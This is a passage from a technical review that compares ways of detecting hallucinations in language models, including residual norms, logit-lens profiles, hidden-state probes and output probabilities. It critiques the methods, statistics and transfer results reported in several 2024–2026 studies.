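In LLaMA-3-8B, this ratio was below 1 in nearly all layers and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. For associated errors, it stayed close to 1 throughout. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two kinds of error appeared in earlier layers.

They also measured the norm of what attention carried from the name to the last token. It was large in LLaMA's middle layers for both correct answers and associated errors, and consistently smaller for unassociated errors. Both norms therefore fit the pattern in their probe results, and neither average can be used to catch an error like "Chicago".

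Even for unassociated errors, a ratio of 0.95 doesn't say how well the norm would work as a detector. That depends on how much the norm varies within each group, which Cheang and colleagues don't report. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, and their means are $\mu_c$ for correct answers and $\mu_u$ for unassociated errors, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_u}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)$$

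where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For a gap of 5%, the AUROC is about 0.76 if the standard deviation is 5% of the mean, and about 0.64 if it is 10%. Page views alone reached 0.87 on the same kind of error in LLaMA. To match that, the norm's standard deviation would have to be only about 3% of the mean.

Associated errors would lower the detector's overall AUROC. If their norms have the same distribution as those of correct answers, the AUROC on them is 0.5. With LLaMA's natural mix of errors, an AUROC of 0.76 on unassociated errors would then become about 0.72 overall.

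### Norms and familiar names

Cheang and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects how often a name occurs in the training data. They cite Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, for the claim that more frequent entities have larger norms. But that study measured norms in image classifiers and didn't measure entity frequency.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then rotated the test images or added noise. In the later layers, the vectors' norms shrank as the images became less like the training data. The vectors for unfamiliar images aligned less closely with the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies, so the matrix amplified them less. The network's constant terms then dominated the output, which moved towards the best prediction possible without the image.

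However, images altered deliberately to fool the digit classifier had larger norms than the originals. In a model that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring reduced the norm, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels increased it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. Unfamiliar input can therefore produce a large norm if it resembles something the network has learned to detect.

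Cheang and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in language models. At the layer where norms for unassociated errors differed most, they measured how much of the input to the MLP's last weight matrix lay along the directions the matrix amplifies most. This share was lower for unassociated than for associated errors in both LLaMA and Mistral. The result supports the explanation, but the evidence linking norms to frequency is still indirect. Unassociated errors have smaller norms and involve less popular people, but this doesn't show that popularity predicts the norm for individual names.

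Abbasi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rare words tend to have larger starting vectors. The relationship between frequency and vector size may therefore reverse between the input and the middle layers, although the input result concerns single words and the middle-layer result concerns whole names.

A familiar name doesn't guarantee a well-learned fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied OLMo, a model family with public training data, and scored how well a simple linear rule captured the way the model links subjects to objects. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together, and at 0.66 with how often the subject occurred at all. These figures don't concern norms, but if norms mainly track how familiar a name is, they miss co-occurrence, which was more strongly correlated with the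 score. Even frequent co-occurrence wouldn't distinguish the city where Obama worked from the city where he was born.

### Norms in a second model

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) uses norms differently. Its detector gives a source document, a question and a finished answer to a small open-weight model, and uses that model's activations to judge whether the source supports the answer. This works even when the answer came from a commercial model whose activations are private.

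Singh and colleagues' detector uses eighteen signals, including the residual norm at each layer, the slope of that norm across layers and the norm of each MLP's output. They expected the residual norm to grow steadily for faithful answers and to level off early for hallucinated ones. They trained the detector on about 72,000 labelled examples with seven reader models, and the best version for each reader had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth.

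The norms seem to have contributed little. In one of the trained classifiers, a random forest, attention to the source document and attention entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads, together accounted for over 88% of the feature importance.

This comparison is somewhat biased against the norms, because the two attention signals include a separate number for every attention head. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, they make up 1,568 of the 1,647 inputs, or 95%, so they would account for most of the total importance even if every input were equally useful. A better test would be to retrain the detector without the norms and measure how much worse it performs.

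The norms also differed in how well they transferred to new data. Singh and colleagues trained the detector on source documents cut to 1,200 characters, then tested it on a new collection with sources of about 3,000 characters. The MLP norm reversed direction for all seven readers, so values that had been associated with hallucinations were now associated with faithful answers. The slope of the residual norm remained stable, but the residual norm itself isn't on their list of stable signals.

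These norms come from a different model that reads the answer after it is written, so they cannot locate a retrieval error in the model that wrote it. They do show that a norm can be one of many inputs to a trained detector.

### Conditions for use

A norm comparison should use the same model, layer and token position throughout. Otherwise, the norm's growth with depth or a single large activation can easily outweigh a 5% difference between answers. For names, the last token is a sensible position, because Geva and colleagues found that the model collects a subject's attributes there. An average over the whole name could depend on how many tokens the name has, since the early tokens of an unusual surname may carry little information about the person.

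The groups should also be similar in popularity and length. If the gap disappears when right and wrong answers concern equally well-known people, the norm was only a proxy for page views. Length matters because Singh and colleagues found the reversal in a new collection of longer documents, although that collection also differed from their training data in other ways.

Anyone who uses norms to rank layers should check the ranking against activation patching on a sample of questions. Even direct logit attribution, which accounts for direction and not only size, disagreed with patching in Nadaf's tests. One way to check is to patch every block for a few dozen questions and count how many of the ten most influential blocks are also among the ten with the largest norms. The sample should include false answers, because a ranking that holds for correct recall may not hold for errors.

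A detector also needs a threshold, which the user should test on answers not used to choose it. The same test should show whether adding the norm to the output scores improves detection. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) added complete hidden states to a strong detector that already combined several kinds of output information. AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. A single norm contains far less information than a hidden state, so it is likely to improve such a detector only slightly.

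Residual-norm comparisons need a new check whenever the model changes. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one entry in the input to a particular MLP controls whether massive activations appear, and that its position is fixed for each model. A high value triggers them in some models and a low value in others. The role of late layers also depends on the model's design. In 32-layer models tested by *DepthBench* (2026), about 1% of the causal scores for late layers exceeded 0.45 in the standard design, compared with about 16% in an alternative called Full AttnRes.

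Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is another reason to repeat the check. Cheang and colleagues generated their answers in a 16-bit format, so their ratios may not hold for a 4-bit version of the same model.

Even a small shift in the norms could make a fixed threshold miss more errors. Suppose the standard deviation is 5% of the mean and the threshold lies halfway between correct answers and unassociated errors. The detector then catches 69% of unassociated errors and wrongly flags 31% of correct answers. If quantisation raised every norm by 2.5%, the detector would catch only about half of those errors with the same threshold. The AUROC would stay the same, because the order of the answers wouldn't change.

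### Choosing layers and blocking answers

Norms are most useful where a mistake does little harm, such as when choosing which layers to inspect first. Nadaf needed about 30 minutes to patch all 64 blocks for one pair of responses. Patching only the ten blocks with the largest relative updates would take about five minutes, and a poor choice would mainly waste that time. A few blocks with small norms are also worth patching, since the late layers in Llama 3.1 70B mattered for the current prediction despite their small relative updates.

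Using the detector to decide whether to show an answer to a user is much riskier. If it screened LLaMA's answers in Cheang and colleagues' data with the halfway threshold, before any quantisation, it would block 31% of the correct answers and, assuming associated errors have the same norms, only 31% of those errors. About 57% of the answers it let through would still be wrong, compared with 71% before screening.

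## How the signals compare on the same answers

Detection scores from different papers are hard to compare. In the TriLens experiments, SAPLMA, the classifier trained on hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on HaluEval. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.54 for SAPLMA on the same benchmark. The two teams used different models and presented the answers differently, so both scores could be correct.

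A fair comparison would compute every signal on the same answers from one model, with a single set of labels. It would train all the classifiers on the same labelled examples, because a trained probe has an advantage over an untrained average. It would also include a baseline that uses only the text of the question and answer. If that baseline had an AUROC of 0.77 and a probe scored 0.80, most of the probe's performance might come from the wording.

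None of the studies below meets all these conditions, and none scores output probability, a logit-lens profile and layer attribution side by side.

### Four signals before the first token

*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) made an early comparison using six open models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that matched human judgement in 98 of 100 cases.

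Snyder and colleagues recorded four signals after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything: the output probabilities, the last layer's attention weights, its MLP activations, and an attribution score for each token of the question. They computed the attribution scores with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input token contributed to the prediction. Layer attribution estimates the contribution of each block instead.

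Across the six models and four sets of questions, classifiers trained on a single signal had an average AUROC of 0.73 for MLP activations, 0.71 for attention weights, 0.65 for output probabilities and 0.48 for input attribution. Giving one classifier all four signals brought no improvement.

This was a weak test of output probability, because at least 96% of the responses began with a line break. The probabilities at that position mostly reflect how the model will format its response, not which answer it will give. Correctness was also easy to predict from the activations on some questions. Falcon-40B got only 6% of the birthplaces right, so a classifier could do well by recognising the few famous people in the set.

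### Lens readings, hidden states and MLP contributions

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) came closer to a three-way comparison. They had six models answer questions from TriviaQA and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), then trained random forests (groups of decision trees) to predict which answers were correct.

One classifier used logit-lens features from every layer, including the entropy and the rank and probability of the token the model eventually chose. Another used the hidden state of a single layer at the first answer token. A third used the parametric knowledge score from ReDeEP, which measures how much each MLP changes the lens reading. With $q_l^{\text{before}}$ and $q_l^{\text{after}}$ for the readings on either side of the MLP in layer $l$,

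$$P_l = \mathrm{JS}\big(q_l^{\text{before}},\; q_l^{\text{after}}\big)$$

This is the closest the study comes to layer attribution, but the score doesn't distinguish raising a word's probability from lowering it. For example, if only two words are possible, an MLP that raises the probability of "Honolulu" from 0.2 to 0.8 gets the same score as one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2.

The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA. The last column is for a simpler method, in which the model answers and then rates its own confidence from 0 to 100.

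| Model | Lens features | Hidden state | MLP score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The lens features did best for every model. On MMLU they scored between 0.71 and 0.94, while the MLP score fell to between 0.54 and 0.56. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so how much stored knowledge the MLPs add at that position may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

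The hidden state was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its classifier used one layer at one token position, while the lens classifier used all layers and token positions, including the final layer, where the lens reading is the output probability itself. A random forest also splits on one entry of the vector at a time, which works better when a few features are informative than when the signal is spread over thousands of entries.

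Liu and colleagues also trained one classifier on the final layer's lens features and another on those of all earlier layers. The earlier layers gave a higher AUROC for all six models. This is evidence that the profile adds information beyond the output, although the second classifier also had many more features. The final layer's entropy and cross-entropy were the most important individual features in the full classifier. The study has no text-only baseline, so some of the signal could come from the question's difficulty or subject.

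### A control that uses only text

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested how much of the reported progress in detection comes from the benchmarks. They compared 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and ran a few on 11 other models. In their setup, each prompt in four of the datasets contains both a correct and a false answer, so a detector might succeed by recognising differences in wording.

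Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text control measures how much the answers' wording overlaps, without using the model. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval's supplied answers. Their probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on the same answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

The control's formula compares a false answer with the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in normal use. It also gives one number for the pair, so ranking the two answers would take a further step that the paper doesn't describe. A classifier trained on the question and answer text would be a better control. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the control.

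SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on the supplied HaluEval answers fits this explanation. DRIFT averages hidden states over the whole response, while SAPLMA uses only the last token's, which may carry less information about the wording.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B on the three datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider most informative. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and HaluBench covers questions from several fields.

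| Method | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Classifier trained on log-probabilities | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| DoLa | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| HalluShift | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Text control | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |

Across all 12 models, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, and 0.71 and 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

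The comparison includes no classifier trained on a logit-lens profile and no layer attribution. DoLa, the closest to a lens method, contrasts the logits of early and late layers to improve generated text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used that contrast as a detection score. A single contrast leaves out most of a profile, so DoLa's weak results don't show that a method such as TriLens would fail.

### Problems with the two harder datasets

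On HaluBench, the text control scores 0.77 in the results table but about 0.50 in a diagram in the same paper. The higher value is probably correct, because the paper's reported gap of 0.144 between DRIFT and the control depends on it. Wording therefore helps considerably to predict hallucinations on HaluBench too, though the probes score well above the control.

It is also doubtful that the tested models wrote the HaluBench answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated and labelled by an automatic judge. But they list a single split of 250 right and 250 wrong answers for the dataset, and 12 models writing their own answers would be unlikely to all produce that split. They also report a score of 0.97 on HaluBench for another of their methods, which they say requires supplied answers. If another system wrote the answers, the score of 0.91 applies to checking finished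 text, not to catching the model's own errors.

According to the paper's text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists 0.78 for a method based on the variance of activations across samples and 0.39 for one called PRISM. Either the text or the table must be wrong. Chance can't explain the 0.78. The dataset has 153 responses of one class and 347 of the other, so an uninformative detector would score between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of tests, or between 0.38 and 0.62 if tested on only a held-out fifth of the data.

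Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that RAGTruth remains unsolved for detectors that use activations, but TPA and the detector from Singh and colleagues both did far better than chance on it. Training set size may partly explain the difference. Singh and colleagues' detector was trained on tens of thousands of examples, while the probes in PARALLAX had about 400, from which DRIFT had to learn weights for 49,164 features.

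### Why an average can fail where a classifier succeeds

In the HaluBench results, mean log-probability scored 0.56 and a classifier trained on log-probabilities scored 0.76. Both used the same token probabilities, but the classifier also received their minimum, variance, slope and entropy.

The mean token probability can stay high even when an answer contains one improbable token. The minimum and the variance are more sensitive to that token, and a classifier can learn whether this pattern tends to indicate an error.

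Shapiro and colleagues' HALT also uses the order of the values and was trained on far more responses, so its good results are compatible with mean log-probability performing close to chance.

Some of the gain may still come from wording. The trained classifier scores 0.76 on HaluBench, no better than the text control's 0.77, and log-probabilities partly reflect style, such as how formulaic a sentence is. A text classifier also came fairly close to HALT on Shapiro and colleagues' benchmark.

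Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that average log-probabilities barely differed between true and false responses on TruthfulQA and RAGTruth. They take this as evidence that models assign high probability to wrong tokens. But the TruthfulQA answers came with the dataset, so the result there doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own errors.

### A distance and a direction

HalluShift did worse than guessing on HaluBench, although it uses some of the same layers as DRIFT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's implementation of HalluShift uses one number, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the hidden states at 60% and 85% of the network's depth.

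This distance measures how far the vector turned but not which way. Suppose the earlier state is (1, 0), and the later state is (0.87, 0.5) for a true answer and (0.87, -0.5) for a false one. The vector turns by 30 degrees in both cases, so both answers get a score of 0.13. The change is (-0.13, 0.5) for the true answer and (-0.13, -0.5) for the false one, so a linear probe could separate the two perfectly by the sign of the second entry.

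The AUROC of 0.31 means the ranking was informative but backwards. False answers in HaluBench apparently tended to turn the vector less than true ones, whereas HalluShift assumes the opposite.

DRIFT gives a linear classifier the full difference vector for each pair of four upper layers, along with the cosine and the length of the difference. Learning a direction seems to matter more than comparing layers. A version that concatenated the layers' hidden states without taking differences also scored 0.91 on HaluBench, as did SAPLMA, which uses a single layer.

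### How much of the signal lies in one direction

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined the direction that such probes learn. They had three models of seven to eight billion parameters read true and false responses from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, and took the hidden state at the last token. If $\mu_0$ is the average state for true responses and $\mu_1$ the average for false ones, the mean shift is

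$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Scoring each response only by its position along $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.83. A logistic regression on the whole vector, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.95. When Lee and colleagues removed the component along $\delta$ from every state, detection AUROC fell to 0.50.

That last result, the fall to chance, would occur on any data, because removing $\delta$ makes the two groups' averages equal, and a logistic regression trained on groups with equal averages gives every feature a weight of zero. The result therefore can't rule out other differences between true and false responses, such as a difference in spread. A better argument for a simple signal is that none of 12 more elaborate probe designs clearly beat the logistic regression.

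The rise from 0.83 to 0.95 also shows that the other directions are useful. They contain no average difference themselves, but they can help cancel noise. Suppose the first entry of a vector is a truth signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The mean shift lies entirely along the first entry, but the best classifier needs both. For example, a true response with signal 1 and noise -3 gives (-2, -3), and a false one with signal -1 and noise 3 gives (2, 3). The first entry ranks the false response higher, but subtracting the second entry recovers the signals, 1 and -1.

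Lee and colleagues found that shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for making this correction, reached 0.92 and closed 73% of the gap between the single direction and the full classifier. The hard part of fitting a probe is apparently estimating how thousands of entries vary together, which may explain why complicated designs improve results so little.

The choice of layer also made little difference. The best single layer was 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. LayerMix, which averages probes from the five best layers, scored 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.941 for the middle layer.

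Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting, where the model reads matched true and false responses. In their check, response length alone scored no more than 0.61, but other properties of the text may also distinguish true from false responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text control reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

### Probes against the text of a derivation

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) make a stricter comparison with text in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They had Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters work through hard maths problems in writing. The text baseline used 11 features of this written reasoning, including sentence length, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked or retracted a step.

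A hidden-state probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The text baseline reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum meaningful gain.

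They also sampled new continuations from many points in each failed derivation. In some failures, the model still had a fair chance of reaching the right answer from every point tested. In others, it had a chance at the start but lost it at a particular step. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe for the larger model missed 47% of the first kind and 81% of the second.

A second probe, trained differently on the same layers, reversed this pattern and scored the second kind as more suspect. The errors a probe catches therefore depend partly on its training. No single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the derivation. These are steps in written text, so the result doesn't concern the layer where a recall error begins, but it is another case where detecting an error was easier than locating it.

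### Transfer to other datasets

A second detector called DRIFT (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, *DRIFT*, 2026) has the most favourable results on transfer. It is a small network that takes as input the hidden states from one middle layer of a model answering questions from memory. One version uses only the question's hidden states, so it can run before the model writes anything, and another also uses the answer's.

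With Qwen2.5-7B, the version given the answer had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 on four question-answering datasets, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. Bhatnagar and colleagues chose the best layer for each method and dataset, which may have raised these scores slightly. For the transfer test, they fixed the layer, trained on one dataset and tested on another. The AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 for the version given only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 for the version given the answer.

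Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT transferred much less well. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so its ranking was backwards. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report lower scores in their transfer table than in their main results, even where the training and test data come from the same dataset (for example, 0.80 instead of 0.91 on HaluBench), and they don't explain why.

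The choice of datasets probably accounts for much of the difference. Bhatnagar and colleagues used four sets of questions that a model answers from memory, and many of the errors on all four are likely to come from missing knowledge. Their question-only version runs before the model answers, so it must detect questions the model is likely to get wrong, perhaps because they mention unfamiliar names. This should also work on other sets of trivia questions. The datasets in PARALLAX range from legal cases to summaries of supplied documents. Lee and colleagues found that the mean-shift directions of different datasets were close to orthogonal, which would make a probe trained on one dataset of little use on another.

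Bhatnagar and colleagues state that their detector can find errors caused by missing knowledge, but not those caused by false training data or faulty logic. They didn't measure its performance on each type. If they are right, good transfer between trivia datasets gives little reason to expect the detector to catch a confident wrong answer such as "Chicago".

### Computing cost

Once a model has produced an answer, its hidden states are available at almost no extra cost, and most probes do very little with them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured these times per answer for Llama-3.3-70B:

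| Method | Extra time or work |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on log-probabilities | 2 milliseconds |
| SAPLMA | 111 milliseconds |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT | 1.2 seconds |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 10 more responses, about 10 minutes of GPU time |

The probes' running times probably depend more on the software than on the method, whereas sampling is slow however it is programmed. SAPLMA, for example, multiplies each of 8,192 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which should take far less than a millisecond.

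Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detector uses less than 0.1% of the computation for one token. That is plausible for their smallest network, which has 3 million parameters compared with the language model's 7 billion. The version used for their main results has between 4 and 30 million parameters and processes every token of the question, so it must use more computation, though still less than generating a sentence.

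The paper proposes using these scores to pass doubtful questions to a stronger model. In one test on TriviaQA, rejecting the 20% of questions with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%. But another table gives Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, so the 85.7% baseline is uncertain.

A full logit-lens profile takes more computation than a probe. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so each lens reading takes about 525 million multiplications. Reading all 32 layers takes about 17 billion, roughly twice the work of generating one token. TriLens takes three readings per layer, so scoring each token takes about six times the work of generating one. Tracking only a few chosen words takes far less computation, because it needs only their rows of the output matrix. Direct logit attribution also takes far less, because it needs just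 one dot product for each of the 64 blocks when the two candidate words are known.

Labelling often takes more resources than computation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and their DRIFT came close to their best TruthfulQA performance with 250 labelled answers. LayerMix takes about 35 seconds to score every layer and train its five probes on 5,000 examples, not counting the time needed to label them. The classifier trained on log-probabilities also needs labels, although the paper's cost table lists it as needing none.

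### Which signal detects which error

The table combines these comparisons with results from earlier sections. "Measured" means a study tested the signal on that kind of error, "inferred" means the entry follows from related findings, and "untested" means none of these studies tested it. Values are AUROC unless the cell gives another unit.

| Type of error | Output probability | Logit-lens profile | Layer attribution | Residual norm | Hidden-state probe |
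|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucination | Measured: 0.86–0.89 | Inferred: useful | Inferred: useful | Inferred: weak to moderate | Measured: 0.92–0.93 |
| Associated hallucination | Measured: 0.46–0.49 | Inferred: little use | Inferred: little use | Inferred: little use | Measured: 0.63–0.69 |
| Wrong answer although the model knows the facts | Measured: misses 10–40% of errors | Measured: 88% accuracy | Measured: 0.57 | Untested | Measured: 0.67–0.73 |
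| Answer not supported by a supplied document | Measured: 0.52–0.63 | Inferred: some use | Measured: 0.73–0.91 | Untested alone | Measured: 0.46–0.47 |
| Error in a maths problem | Measured: 0.61–0.63 | Untested | Untested | Untested | Measured: 0.81 |

The measured values come from the same models and answers only in the first two rows, which are from Cheang and colleagues' experiments. The studies in the other rows used different models and questions, so a higher number doesn't mean one signal is better than another.

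The third row comes closest to covering retrieval errors, but its entries measure different things. The 88% for logit-lens profiles comes from Jiang and colleagues, who counted evasive replies among the errors, and those may be easy to recognise. The 0.57 for layer attribution is the ICR Probe's score on Tong and colleagues' questions, and it is unclear how well that probe separates the contributions of attention and the MLPs.

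In the fourth row, the low values for hidden-state probes come from PARALLAX, which had a small training set. The attribution scores come from ReDeEP and TPA. The row's entry giving logit-lens profiles some use is inferred from ReDeEP's MLP score, which uses lens readings.
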